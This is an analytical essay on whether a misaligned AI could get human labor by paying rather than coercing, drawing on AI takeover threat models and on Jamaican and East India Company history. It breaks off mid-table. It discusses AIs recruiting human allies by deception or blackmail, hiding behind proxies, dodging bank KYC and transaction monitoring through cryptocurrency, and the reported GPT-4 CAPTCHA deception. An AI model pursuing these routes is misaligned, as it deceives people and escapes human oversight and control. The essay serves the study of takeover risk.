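# Could an AI secure human labor by paying for it instead of coercing it?

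## The argument from forced labor and the reply that an AI could pay

AI systems run on machines that people build, power and repair. A misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with what its developers and the public want, would therefore still need human workers. Owners and rulers who forced people to work had to contend with slow work, escape and sometimes revolt. Some people take comfort from that record, since an AI that ruled by force might have the same trouble. One reply is that an AI with money would not need force, because it could hire people who wanted the job.

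### What AI systems need people for

According to *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a large AI data center needs land, cooling, grid access, transformers, substations and backup power, as well as crews to build and operate all of it. Data centers also depend on chip factories, which depend on mines. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, proposed a definition for the point at which AI could do without the people in all these places. She defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots that sustain them, that could keep copying itself indefinitely even if every human died tomorrow.

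To stay running, the AIs would have to operate robots that maintain the power supply and the buildings. To grow, they would also have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch those into chips, and construct new buildings and power plants. AIs meet the definition of self-sufficient only if they already do the necessary work, not if they are merely able to. If people were still running a power plant when they died, the robots needed to replace them might not exist, and an AI capable of running the plant might not manage to build them in time. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, but the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks that is much too early.

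Nobody seems to have counted the people AI depends on now. In Cotra and Lee's 2026 debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra guessed that there were tens of millions and wished that someone would map the whole chain. Lee mentioned loggers, miners and the people who climb telephone poles to replace fiber-optic cable. He stressed that these workers are scattered, because if a material comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine.

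Cotra also thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while still depending on people for key physical tasks. The argument from forced labor is about that period.

### The argument

1. Until it becomes self-sufficient, a misaligned AI needs human labor.
2. Forced workers have slowed down, broken equipment, run away and revolted.
3. An AI that took power would have to force people to work, so its machines would depend on workers with good reason to stop them.
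4. Such an AI could not hold power securely, and if it foresaw this it would have a reason not to try.

The writer Samuel Butler offered a similar reassurance in 1863, when he supposed that machines would treat people kindly because machines depend on people for their existence. Lo and Zhao (2026) use his line as the epigraph to *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, but their own evolutionary model supports him only under two conditions. People must direct their help, such as restoring AI systems after a failure, toward the systems that have benefited them, and those systems must continue to need it.

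Bargaining theory leads to a similar place. In the model of Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, an AI that cares nothing for people leaves them a share of the world's resources only as payment for what they supply. Let $\theta$ stand for the AI's independence, from 0 (it produces nothing without people) to 1 (it loses nothing without them). The AI and humanity can both come out ahead of where they would be without each other only if

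$$\theta < 1 - \max(\bar{x}, x_h),$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the share of resources that keeps human labor and institutions going and $x_h$ is the share people need to live as well as they did before AI. Suppose that 20 percent keeps people working and that they need 30 percent to live as before. The AI's independence then has to stay below 0.7. In both models dependence protects people for a while and then wears off. The argument from forced labor makes a further claim about the time before it wears off, namely that an AI could not reliably get the work out of people by force.

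Lee came close to saying this. Cotra had asked him about a society in which an AI makes the decisions and people wear cameras, along with earpieces that tell them what to do with their hands. He agreed this was possible in theory, but he didn't think people would put up with it and hoped they wouldn't. Cotra worried that once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a few coerced people or willing defectors might be enough.

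Coerced labor is work that someone obtains by force or threat from a worker who may not refuse or leave. The legal test is similar. The US Department of Labor's *Forced labour and related concepts* quotes the International Labour Organization's 1930 convention, which describes forced labor as work exacted "under the menace of any penalty" from a person who has not volunteered for it. Wage labor is work for agreed pay by someone who is legally free to refuse it or quit.

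In *Slave Resistance*, the historian James Sweet writes that enslaved people in British North America and the United States resisted mostly at work. When an owner raised the workload or cut rations, they slowed down, feigned illness, broke tools and sabotaged production. Owners could do little about this without risking worse interruptions, so the two sides often settled into customary terms. Tens of thousands of people had run away by the Civil War. Armed revolt was rare. Sweet counts at least nine revolts between 1691 and 1865, none of which overthrew slavery. In the Americas, only the Haitian Revolution did that. Owners held the weapons and watched their workers' movements. In the bloodiest American revolt, Nat Turner's in 1831, the rebels killed sixty white people, and more than 100 enslaved people died in the fighting and reprisals.

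This is stronger evidence that forced workers resist than that their masters cannot hold power. Slavery in North America lasted more than two centuries despite constant resistance, and an AI that could watch every worker at once would presumably be harder to conspire against than a planter was. On the other hand, a broken hoe cost a planter very little, while a technician who quietly misadjusts a machine in a chip factory could do damage that takes far longer to find.

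Economic theory complicates the picture of the slow forced worker. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, model an employer who can spend money on "guns", their shorthand for every means of coercion from armed guards to friendly courts. A worker compares the job with the outside option, the best that he or she could get by refusing or leaving. In slightly simplified notation, the worker accepts if

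$$W - P - c \ge \bar{u} - g,$$

where $W$ is expected pay, $P$ is expected punishment on the job, $c$ is the cost of the effort, $\bar{u}$ is the outside option and $g$ is the harm that the employer would do to a worker who refused. Guns work by lowering the right-hand side. In this model coercion raises effort. An employer who wants hard work has to reward success, and hard workers succeed often, so the rewards add up; threats let the employer avoid paying them. The result fits the view of the economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman that slavery in the American South was productive.

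Acemoglu and Wolitzky also find a drawback to coercion. In their model, employers coerce more productive workers harder, so workers avoid learning skills that would make them more productive in that particular job. This may explain why coercion has been common in low-skilled, strenuous work and rare in work that takes specialized skill or care. Much of the labor behind AI requires this kind of skill. Lee mentions the thousands of people in Taiwan's chip industry who know which settings a specific machine needs, which is hard to learn from textbooks. An AI that relied on force might therefore run mines tolerably well but chip factories badly.

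### The reply

The reply grants that an AI needs workers and that forced workers resist. It continues:

1. Forced workers resisted because somebody was forcing them.
2. An AI with money could offer people more than their outside option, and they would come of their own accord.
3. People who chose a job and can leave it lack those motives to sabotage it, flee from it or revolt.
4. The record of forced labor therefore does not show that an AI that pays would be at its workers' mercy.

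In the inequality above, the AI sets $P$ and $g$ to zero and raises $W$ until the worker accepts. The inequality applies whether the employer is a human or an AI. But a free worker can still refuse any wage because an AI is offering it, quit at a bad moment, or strike for more. Paying workers instead of coercing them removes the motives for refusal that came from force, but other motives may replace them, depending on the workers and the job.

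Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made many of these points early, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes. To answer the objection that AIs without bodies could not be dangerous, he imagined an AI able to do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. He estimated that whoever trained it could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. The copies could earn money, for instance by trading in financial markets, and could recruit "human allies" to rent servers and buy property. Because people would officially own the property, the authorities would struggle to detect the danger or respond to it. In a footnote, he added that an AI might make its own deals by signing an agreement digitally and wiring the funds from a bank account or sending cryptocurrency.

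Karnofsky says little about wages in the essay. He imagines AIs recruiting human allies through manipulation, deception, blackmail, or sincere promises of better treatment once AIs are in charge, though he also imagines AIs giving them valuable intellectual property and instructions for making a lot of money. He does not ask whether these allies would keep working for years, or who would dig the quartz. The simpler idea that AIs would pay people for their labor has since become familiar. In February 2026, the news outlet Semafor wrote that AI safety activists had often warned of disembodied agents paying people to work for them.

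### Open hiring, hidden hiring, and an AI that rules

The reply that an AI could pay its workers can mean three quite different things, and it is stronger in some senses than in others. The AI might be a customer on a job site, for example, or the government of a continent.

One way an AI agent could pay for labor is to hire people openly under existing law, so that they know an AI is hiring them. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as email, a browser or a payment card. Some agents already hire people this way. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examines RentAHuman, a marketplace that launched in February 2026 for AI agents to hire people. An AI is not a legal person, meaning a human being or organization that the law allows to own property, make contracts and face lawsuits, so some legal person has to take legal responsibility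 for the agent. If the work amounts to employment, there also has to be an employer of record, the legal person that formally employs the worker and owes the pay, taxes and protections, and that employer can refuse.

In hidden hiring, the workers do not know that an AI is behind the job, or do not know what the job is for. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) revisits a well-known test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 used a cover story to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA. A human researcher had suggested and helped along much of this, though press reports made it sound spontaneous. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers an agent that assembles a team for a crime and tells each member only what that member needs to know. Such workers can walk away, so nobody is coercing them, but they are not fully free, at least by the standard of the European Labour Authority's *Forced labour*, which ties voluntary work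 to free and informed consent. If they learn the truth, they may quit or go to the police, so secrecy can create the kind of resistance that pay was supposed to prevent.

The remaining possibility is a ruling AI that pays: it has already taken power and buys labor from the people who live under it. No court or bank can stop it, and the puzzle is why it would pay at all. The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, models an AI that is too strong for people to punish and that can trade with them, tax them or take everything they have. If people cannot escape and the AI expects to stay, taxing beats taking everything when

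$$\delta(S - s) \ge S - T.$$

Here $S$ is the amount the AI gets by taking everything once, $s$ is the smaller amount it takes in each later period from people who no longer have much reason to produce, $T$ is the amount it collects in each period by taxing them instead, and $\delta$, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to the next period relative to this one. With $S = 10$, $T = 6$ and $s = 2$, the AI taxes if $\delta$ is at least one half. It never pays people, because Thompson assumes that trade yields it less than any of the alternatives. He adds that the same reasoning applies to enslavement, where a patient AI would leave the enslaved enough to remain productive.

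Thompson's ruling AI pays people only in a bleaker version of the situation, where it has a single chance to take what they have. People can respond by producing no more than they need to live on, and an AI that is patient enough will then pay in advance for goods that it cannot steal because nobody has made them yet. It pays because people can credibly withhold their labor, which is the same power that the original argument relied on.

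It is also harder to tell which workers are free. Acemoglu and Wolitzky count a justice system that favors employers as a means of coercion, and Mohseni notes that people can lose land, energy and materials to AI through competition, without any fighting. If an AI owned the farms and ran the courts, workers might keep the legal right to quit but have no other way to support themselves. The AI could then get them to accept almost any wage without threatening anyone in particular.

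### What an AI would have to manage

For the reply to succeed, six conditions have to hold.

1. The AI has to get money, whether by earning it, receiving it as a gift or stealing it. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) argues that, for an AI, acquiring cryptocurrency is nearly the same thing as acquiring resources, since people so readily swap it for goods and services.
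2. It has to hold the money. Banks have a duty of customer identification, often called "know your customer" or KYC: they must establish who a customer is before they open an account. Cryptocurrency offers a way around the bank, including in the form of stablecoins, digital tokens, usually from a company, that aim to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar.
3. It has to find willing workers, people with the right skills for whom the offer beats the outside option and who do not object to the employer.
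4. It has to get reliable work from them. Someone who takes the job can still do it badly, and an AI without a body has to check the result through cameras, sensors and other people's reports.
5. It has to pay them without anyone stopping it. Banks and payment firms carry out transaction monitoring, which means that they screen payments for patterns they must examine or report.
6. It has to afford enough labor. An errand costs a few dollars, while Cotra's guess of tens of millions of people implies a payroll the size of a country's.

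A ruling AI could issue its own currency and run its own banks, so its remaining problems would be finding willing workers, getting reliable work and the total cost. An AI that hires openly can explain its payments to a bank if a legal person will vouch for them. Hidden hiring is the hardest to expand, because each additional worker adds a payment that a bank might notice and a person who might work out who the employer is.

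## Jamaica before and after slavery, 1831 to 1865

Jamaica offers a rough test of whether an AI could secure human labor by paying for it. The island's sugar estates ran on coerced labor until the 1830s and on wage labor afterward, often under the same planters. Enslaved Jamaicans rebelled in 1831, and one of their demands was pay. They won the right to wages in 1838. Free Jamaicans rebelled again in 1865, so wages cannot have removed every cause of revolt.

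### A strike for wages

In 1831, about 30,000 white people and roughly 300,000 enslaved people lived in Jamaica. That April, British abolitionists began a campaign in the House of Commons for immediate emancipation. Jamaica's planters responded with months of public meetings, where speakers called for armed revolt against Britain, and newspapers printed the speeches. According to *The Jamaica Slave Rebellion of 1831* (Reckord, 1968), the meetings made the campaign's effect on the island far more explosive. A rumor spread that Britain had already freed the slaves and that the planters were hiding the news.

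Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved domestic servant in Montego Bay, could read, kept up with the campaign in England, and led a class of converts in the Baptist church. He planned for people to stop work after the Christmas holiday, when the cane harvest was due to begin and the estates needed the most hands. They would sit down and refuse to work until their masters acknowledged that they were free and agreed to pay them. According to the Jamaica Gleaner (2023), Sharpe thought the masters would find it very hard to force everybody to work at once. His aides recruited at prayer meetings, asking a chosen few to stay behind and swear on the Bible not to work after Christmas. *Sam Sharpe Jamaican Rebellion* (2019), a collection of documents for students, includes Edward Hylton's account of the oath, which said that they would work as before if the master paid them, but would fight anyone who tried to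 make them work as slaves.

It is uncertain how peaceful Sharpe meant the strike to be. In jail he told the missionary Henry Bleby he had planned only passive resistance, even if the whites shot hostages. Two of his lieutenants, Robert Gardner and Thomas Dove, claimed he had planned an armed revolt and chosen Christmas because the whites would be away in the towns and their guns would be easy to take. In testimony put online by the University of Southampton, a witness described Sharpe with a gun, but remembered the oath as a promise not to work unless people knew what they were working for. The courts were hanging people, so everyone had reason to slant their accounts. Reckord suggests the leaders may have wanted most people to strike while a smaller number fought in support.

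The rising began on the evening of December 27, 1831, with a fire at the Kensington estate in St. James parish. Ogborn (2024) writes in *Fire in Jamaica, 1831–32* that tens of thousands of people joined the strikes, the burning and the fighting. Other estimates go as high as 60,000, or a fifth of the enslaved population. Fires damaged 207 properties in about four weeks, and the planters claimed more than £1.1 million in losses, a figure they had an incentive to exaggerate.

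A sugar estate was easy to burn because making sugar required fire. Enslaved workers boiled the cane juice over furnaces fed with wood and dried cane waste, and the sheds that held the waste caught fire most readily. The people who tended the furnaces knew where to set a fire. Where an estate had a mill and boiling house, the rebels usually burned them. At Unity Hall, though, somebody persuaded three men to leave these buildings standing because, a witness said, "it will be useful to them if the Country came good." They seem to have expected to go on making sugar as free people. This is about the best evidence from Jamaica for the reply, since it suggests that workers who hope to gain from a machine have a reason to protect it.

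Soldiers and militiamen crushed the rising by early 1832. The official death toll was 14 white people and 207 enslaved people. Reckord doubts the second number because militiamen also shot suspects without trial, in one case an hour after a general had pardoned everyone on the estate. The courts then tried 626 people, and the authorities executed 312 of them, including a man whose offense was cooking one of the estate's hogs. They hanged Sharpe in May 1832.

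Parliament passed the act abolishing slavery the next year. In Ogborn's view, the rising and the planters' revenge showed Parliament and the British public that slavery could continue only through more and more violence against people who would never accept it. But the campaign for immediate abolition was already under way and had helped set off the rising, so the rebels probably hastened abolition more than they caused it.

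The enslaved people who joined Sharpe's rising lost the fighting within weeks. Emancipation came through the British Parliament, which had the power to overrule the planters and faced a public that cared about slavery. This makes the history of forced labor less reassuring as a guide to AI. An AI that had taken over the world would have no parliament above it, so a rising like Sharpe's might end in executions with no reform to follow.

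Historians disagree about what the rebels wanted. Reckord thinks they were fighting for the right to sell their labor for wages. Michael Craton, whose account Ogborn presents alongside hers, thinks they wanted to live as small farmers, growing food to eat and sell and working for wages only some of the time. The disagreement matters a great deal to whether an AI could secure labor by paying for it, because people who want a farm may turn down a job that would satisfy people who want wages.

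### What a free worker will accept

Written out in full, the condition for accepting a job in the model of Acemoglu and Wolitzky treats success and failure at the work separately:

$$a(w_h - p_h) + (1-a)(w_l - p_l) - c(a) \ge \bar{u} - g.$$

Here $a$ is the worker's effort, measured as the chance that the work succeeds. The worker gets pay $w_h$ and punishment $p_h$ after a success, and $w_l$ and $p_l$ after a failure. As before, $c$ is the cost of the effort, $\bar{u}$ the outside option and $g$ the harm that follows a refusal.

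Take a cane cutter who could make 10 a week on his own plot. To succeed 80 percent of the time he has to put in effort that costs him 2, and the planter pays him only when he succeeds. If he is free, the planter has to offer 15 for a success, since

$$0.8 \times 15 - 2 = 10.$$

Now let the planter threaten anyone who refuses with a harm of 4. Refusing is then worth only 6. The planter can cut the pay for a success to 11 and punish a failure by 4, and the cutter will still accept:

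$$0.8 \times 11 - 0.2 \times 4 - 2 = 6.$$

The cutter is still better off by 15 if he succeeds than if he fails, so he works just as hard as before. But the planter's average wage bill has dropped from 12 to 8.80. The planter never has to carry out the threat to punish refusal, because the cutter doesn't refuse.

Only the difference $\bar{u} - g$ matters in this condition, so a planter who may no longer threaten people who refuse can get the same result by taking away land worth 4 a week to the cutter, provided he can still punish bad work. This is roughly what happened after slavery. Carvalho and Dippel write that Caribbean planters lowered wages mainly by making smallholding less attractive, partly because abolitionists in London were watching the plantations themselves.

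In *The Causes of Slavery* (1969, published 1970), the economist Evsey Domar explained why landowners might be so concerned about other people's access to land. He starts from a country with plenty of good land that anyone may farm. A hired man there will not work for less than he could make on his own farm, and paying him that much leaves the landowner with nothing. Free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work therefore cannot all exist together, although any two can. A government that wants to support a class of landowners has to stop the peasants from moving. Domar had Russia in mind, where peasants were free in 1550 and serfs a century later, after conquest had opened up vast new lands and labor had become scarce.

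Domar himself recognized that free land leads to serfdom only if the government intervenes, and that his model could not predict when it would. After the Black Death, England had fewer workers and more land for each of them, yet serfdom did not come back. VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* explains that some historians concluded the opposite of Domar, that scarce labor weakened serfdom because peasants could leave and take up vacant holdings.

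In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a shortage of workers can either increase or reduce coercion. When workers are scarce, less gets produced, its price rises, and forcing people to produce more becomes more profitable. But scarce workers also have better outside options, which makes coercion less worthwhile because employers then ask for less effort and pay for fewer successes. Scarcity increases coercion overall only if it raises the price of the product by more than it raises the outside option. Jamaica sold its sugar in London at a price set by the world market, so a shortage of workers on one island could hardly raise it. By this reasoning, freed people's access to land should have made coercion less profitable in Jamaica, and planters responded by trying to restrict that access.

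### Free workers and their employers

The abolition act put a period of "apprenticeship" between slavery and wage labor. From 1834, the freed people had to keep working for their former masters in return for provisions. They could not leave, so this was still coerced labor. The colonial assemblies ended apprenticeship in 1838, under pressure from the British public. Only the owners received compensation for the end of slavery.

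On August 1, 1838, workers became free to quit. *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages* (Dippel, Greif and Trefler, 2015) covers 14 British sugar colonies from that year until 1913. In many of them, more than half of the former slaves had left the plantations by early fall, though many were back by spring because they could find no other work. Wages rose sharply, stayed high until 1845, and were back at their pre-emancipation level by 1848. These are averages, and wages in Jamaica may have moved differently.

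In Jamaica, freed people could buy small plots in the mountains or squat on abandoned estates. The island had 2,114 small freeholds in 1838, 19,397 in 1845 and 50,000 in 1860. It also had 10,000 squatters by 1844 and perhaps 40,000 by the mid-1860s. Few planters had expected to lose so much of their permanent labor force, according to an essay in History in Focus. Craton described people who wanted to farm, and this evidence fits his picture better than Reckord's, although many smallholders presumably still did some work for wages.

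Sugar production suffered, and Statista reports that the number of Jamaican sugar estates almost halved between 1844 and 1854. The loss of workers was only part of the cause, because Britain phased out the tariff that had favored West Indian sugar between 1846 and 1854. Still, Domar thought that free land, free peasants and landowners could not exist together, and Jamaica now had the first two while its landowners were in trouble.

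The planters had the advantage of a strong position in the island's legislature, the Assembly, and in its courts. Dippel and colleagues describe several ways in which planters in the sugar colonies used the law to get workers back:

- Freed families usually lived in cottages on the estates and grew food on estate land, which they thought should now belong to them. Planters treated them as tenants and made labor the price of staying. A worker who left in midseason, or who would not work the long harvest hours, could lose the cottage and the crops.
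- Colonial governments kept public land off the market, overpriced it, or sold it only in large lots. They also banned freed people from pooling their money to buy a plantation.
- The taxes on a small plot were often much higher than those on a large estate.
- Magistrates, who were often former plantation overseers, treated trespass as theft, so that a person could go to jail for setting foot on an abandoned estate. Even Jamaica's governor, Edward Eyre, complained about this.
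- Jamaica, Trinidad and Guyana spent public money to bring in workers from India under indenture, a contract that bound them to the plantations.

The threat of eviction corresponds to $p_l$ in the condition above, since it punishes a worker who doesn't do what the planter wants. Most of the other measures lower $\bar{u}$. None of these measures requires whipping, and workers subject to them are still legally free to quit.

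Jamaica's budget supports the same conclusion. In the doctoral thesis *Four Essays in Historical and Institutional Economics and Economic Development*, Olivier (2018) found that the police received 13 percent of government spending in 1839 and 23 percent in 1845. Schools got nothing in 1840 and 0.3 percent in 1854. Olivier quotes a historian who explains that the planters expected educated people to stop working on estates. Farm wages were slightly lower in years when the government spent more on police relative to services for the population, but a correlation within one colony is weak evidence of causation.

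The comparison between colonies is stronger evidence. Sugar lost three quarters of its value between 1838 and 1913, which should have lowered wages everywhere. Wages fell by 24 percent in colonies that stayed with sugar, but where sugar collapsed entirely, they rose by 20 percent and the share of people in jail fell by 53 percent. Dippel and colleagues argue that planters there lost power because, once sugar was no longer profitable, they could not afford to keep people off the land, and the remaining employers had to compete with small farms. To check that the link was not a coincidence, they used hurricanes and soil suitability, which planters could not control, to predict where sugar would fail. The decline in coercion statistically accounts for most of the rise in wages.

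Free workers in these colonies also bargained, and they often organized strikes on single plantations. So the planters' main problem after 1838 was that workers could stay home or hold out for more without having to revolt, a problem the reply tends to leave out. An AI with a great deal of money might offer workers more than they could make by farming for themselves. But that is expensive, and the planters, who had the same choice, found it cheaper to make independent farming less worthwhile.

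### Morant Bay

On October 11, 1865, a Baptist deacon named Paul Bogle led several hundred people, some carrying sticks and stones, to the courthouse in Morant Bay, a town in the southeast of the island. The volunteer militia shot seven people dead, and the crowd then attacked the courthouse and burned it down. In all, 25 people died that day. Over the next two days, poor freed people rose up across most of the parish.

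Eyre, the governor who had complained about the magistrates, declared martial law. Troops killed more than 400 people outright and arrested more than 300, many of whom they later executed or flogged. Many of the victims were innocent. The authorities hanged Bogle. They also hanged George William Gordon, an Assembly member who had criticized Eyre, after a hasty military trial on flimsy charges.

The marchers were protesting against poverty and injustice. Floods and a long drought had damaged their crops, and cholera and smallpox had spread across the island. High poll taxes kept most of them from voting. Some days before the march, the police had tried to arrest a man for disrupting a trial at the courthouse. The protest grew out of the previous 27 years of quarrels over land, over courts that planters' allies often ran, and over pay that the planters had worked to keep low.

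The rising ended the Assembly, and in 1866 Britain began to rule Jamaica directly. Olivier blames the rising on the abuses of the planters' government and reports that public investment averaged 7 percent of spending under the Assembly and was 11.5 percentage points higher after the change. But according to Dippel and colleagues, the planters had lost their majority in the Assembly to a party of townspeople by the middle of the century, and up to 38 percent of legislators were black.

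The table sorts the grievances of 1831 and 1865 by what became of them.

| Grievance | Under slavery | By 1865 |
|---|---|---|
| Work without wages | The general rule | Gone, though pay was low |
| No right to leave | Owners could recapture and punish runaways | Gone in law, but leaving could cost a family its home and crops |
| Whipping and sale by owners | Legal | Gone |
| Land | Enslaved people farmed plots that belonged to the owner | Survived, in disputes over cottages, squatting and public land |
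| Courts | Enslaved people could not testify | Survived, because former overseers often sat as magistrates |
| Political power | None | Survived for most people, who could not afford to vote |
| Taxes on small farms | Did not arise | New |

Wages and the right to quit dealt with the first three grievances, apart from the threat of eviction. They did much less about the others, which came from who owned the land and who made the laws. Higher wages would have helped somewhat, since a worker with savings could buy a plot and possibly gain the right to vote. But no employer could have settled these grievances by offering a better job.

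The targets also changed. In 1831 the rebels burned mills and planters' houses across western Jamaica, and in 1865 the crowd burned a courthouse. With only two risings to compare, this could be chance, but we would expect it if wages had reduced some of the anger about work but not the anger at the government. An AI that hired people openly under somebody else's laws might benefit from this, because its workers would blame the government for bad courts and high taxes. A ruling AI would not benefit, because workers would blame it for the courts and taxes too.

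### How far one island can be trusted

Jamaica makes free labor look especially difficult for employers because its workers could leave the estates and farm for themselves. In Barbados and Antigua, planters owned and farmed nearly all the land, and they expected emancipation to change little. Fewer workers left the estates on those two islands and St. Kitts than elsewhere in the Caribbean, and plantations lasted longest there, according to a research summary in the UCLA Anderson Review. Most people who might work for an AI have no farm to fall back on. Their alternative is usually another employer, so their position may be closer to that of the workers in Barbados.

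Scholars explain the contrast between these islands differently. Olivier argues that planters in Barbados and Antigua had enough workers, so they had less need to repress them, while the shortage in Jamaica drove planters to harsher measures. Dippel and colleagues find that in Barbados, where sugar stayed profitable, the share of people in jail rose after emancipation. They argue that planters coerced workers when they had the power to and sugar made it profitable. Both explanations could be partly right, since a shortage of workers gives planters a motive to coerce them and a profitable crop gives planters the means. Evidence from Jamaica alone is not enough to separate the two explanations, or to separate the effect of low pay from the effects of the drought and epidemics in the years before Morant Bay.

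Jamaica is also an imperfect test of what wages can do. The planters who offered jobs in 1838 had owned many of the applicants until 1834, and few of those applicants can have judged the offer on pay alone. An AI would not start with that history. The planters also never tried paying far above the going rate, as Henry Ford later did in Detroit, so Jamaica shows only how workers responded to poor pay.

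## The East India Company's paid army, 1757 to 1857

The English East India Company, a trading company run from London, conquered most of India in the century after 1757 with an army of mainly Indian volunteers. Unlike Jamaica's planters, it had never owned the people it hired. Of the historical cases, this one is closest to what the reply imagines for an AI, because a small group of outsiders gained power over a huge population by paying some of the people in it.

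### How the Company raised the money

The Company used income from trade to pay its first Indian infantrymen, or sepoys, whom a British officer organized in Madras in 1748. At the time, a governor, the Nawab, ruled Bengal, in the northeast, for the Mughal emperor. The Nawab depended on a family of bankers, the Jagat Seths, who controlled his mint, according to Banglapedia's *Jagat Sheth Family*. A new Nawab, Siraj, slapped the head of the family for failing to raise 30 million rupees from the Company and other merchants. The Week's *Bankrolling a battle* (2020) traces the family's plotting against Siraj to this slap, and quotes a French official in Bengal who called the bankers "the movers of the revolution."

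In June 1757, at Plassey, a Company force of about 3,000 defeated the Nawab's army of about 50,000. An Indian historian called Plassey "a transaction, not a battle" (quoted in Roy 2010, *Rethinking the Origins of British India*).

In 1765 the emperor gave the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes. Landlords gathered the tax from the peasants and often failed to hand it over. Earlier governments had sent armed men to collect the money. The Company instead gave landlords firm legal title to their land, which they could sell, and auctioned the estates of those who did not pay. Within 25 years Bengal's revenue rose from about £2 million a year to more than £5 million. Roy attributes the whole increase to taking more from the landlords, since the land produced no more than before.

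A sepoy's basic pay was seven rupees a month, or about £8.40 a year at ten rupees to the pound. The extra £3 million would have covered the basic pay of some 350,000 sepoys, more than twice the Company's entire army in 1808. Officers, horses, guns and campaigns cost far more than privates' wages, and in 1796–97 the Company spent 81 percent of its revenue in India on the army. Indians' taxes were thus paying for the army that was conquering them. An AI could not collect taxes until it governed somewhere, so it would have to earn, borrow or steal the money for its first payroll.

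Even these taxes did not cover the cost of the Company's wars. Its debt grew from 1.2 times its yearly revenue in 1793 to more than three times in 1809, and the Company raised about 90 percent of its war finance in India. Outlook India's *Seths Underwrote The Company Raj* argues that Indian bankers backed the Company because their money was safer with it than with its rivals. By the end of the eighteenth century, Bengal gave the Company a yearly surplus of 25 million rupees, while Mahadji Scindia, a ruler in the Maratha states of western and central India, struggled to net 1.2 million from his lands in Malwa.

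Roy doubts that the bankers' support explains much by itself, because lenders favor whichever government looks able to repay them. That seems right for the later wars but fits the 1750s less well, when the Jagat Seths took the Company's side before it had any Bengal taxes to offer. The alliance did not last, at least in western India. *Banias and the British* (Subramanian 2008) describes how British officials there were eager to curb the bankers' power in the early nineteenth century.

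### What a soldier got

The Company won recruits without offering the highest wage. Around 1800, foot soldiers in the household troops of Maratha chiefs earned eight rupees a month, one more than the Company's sepoys. But Maratha infantry seldom received the pay that regulations promised. Haidar Ali, the ruler of Mysore in southern India, paid his cavalry for fewer days when money was short and expected them to make up the difference by plunder.

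Suppose that a recruit cared only about his average wage and trusted the Company to pay every month. He would prefer the Marathas only if they paid him for at least

$$\frac{7}{8} \times 12 = 10.5$$

months of the year. An employer who pays on time can therefore offer less. The Company was not perfectly reliable either: IANS's *The Sepoy's Paradox* reports that by 1805 it owed its regular troops nearly five months' pay. Its advantage was over rivals who were usually worse.

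The Company also offered pensions, land grants and an honored status, which the National Army Museum in London lists alongside pay as attractions for recruits. Roy found no record of a pension plan in any Indian ruler's army. Under the Company's rules of 1837, a sepoy who was unfit for duty after 15 years received four rupees a month for life. In 1851 the Bengal army had more than 22,000 military pensioners. A pension gives a soldier a reason to want his employer to survive, and William Sleeman, a British officer, thought it was probably the greatest bond between the army and the government.

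Status mattered most in the Bengal army, one of the Company's three armies. The other two were based in Madras and Bombay. The Bengal army recruited mainly high-caste Hindu farmers from Awadh, a kingdom on the Ganges plain, and the districts around it. The army respected their caste rules in the barracks, and many of them felt they ranked higher in the army than at home.

Sepoys only partly fit the definition of wage labor. A man was free not to enlist, but once he had joined, leaving was desertion and refusing orders with others was mutiny. In 1843 the Company annexed Sind, in what is now Pakistan, and withdrew an extra allowance for the troops there. Four Bengal regiments ordered there objected. The Company disbanded one of them, and 38 men from another received sentences ranging from five years in prison to death. It then granted the troops in Sind two more rupees a month. In a civilian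 job, the regiments' refusal would have been a fairly successful strike. Henry Hardinge, then governor-general, observed that sepoys did not regard such bargaining as disloyal, even when it led to mutiny.

### A hundred years of service

About 900 of the Company's 3,000 men at Plassey were European, a ratio of a little over two Indians to each European. Just before the rising of 1857, all three armies together had 232,224 Indian and 45,522 European troops, or about five to one, according to David (2001), *The Bengal Army and the outbreak of the Indian Mutiny*.

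Most of the sepoys at Plassey had come from Madras to fight the ruler of Bengal. Men from Awadh and nearby districts later fought the Marathas and the Sikhs. David points out that someone from the Punjab in 1857 would not have thought of himself as an Indian, so it would be misleading to say the sepoys were fighting their own people. People who took an AI's money might also feel little loyalty to humanity. But they might see a much bigger difference between people and a machine than sepoys saw between one foreign ruler and another.

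The sepoy's wage stayed at seven rupees from about 1800 to 1857. The price of grain nearly doubled between 1796 and 1852, so his pay lost almost half its value, and he had to buy his own food and much of his uniform. He still earned more than field laborers, who made two to six rupees, but by a smaller margin than before.

The Company could get away with this partly because it had conquered the other employers. The historian Gavin Rand writes that it monopolized India's existing markets for soldiers. A sepoy who disliked his pay in 1780 could look for work with the Marathas or Mysore, but by 1850 few such armies were left. The Company had worsened the sepoy's alternatives, much as Jamaica's planters worsened those of freed people. An AI that began by outbidding other employers might do the same once it had driven them out of business. This method is vulnerable because alternatives can return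 suddenly, as they did in 1857, when rebel princes began offering to hire the Company's soldiers.

### Which regiments rose in 1857

The 19th Native Infantry mutinied in Bengal in February 1857, and the Company disbanded it. The general rising began at Meerut, near Delhi, on May 10, with the 3rd Light Cavalry and the 11th and 20th Native Infantry. Three regiments in Delhi joined the next day. Over the following months the rising spread across northern India, and civilians rebelled too, especially in Awadh. All ten of the Bengal army's regular light cavalry regiments either mutinied or were disarmed by British officers who feared they would.

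The table sets pay beside conduct. The percentages come from David's estimates of the number of men in each group.

| Troops | A private's basic pay | Conduct in 1857 |
|---|---|---|
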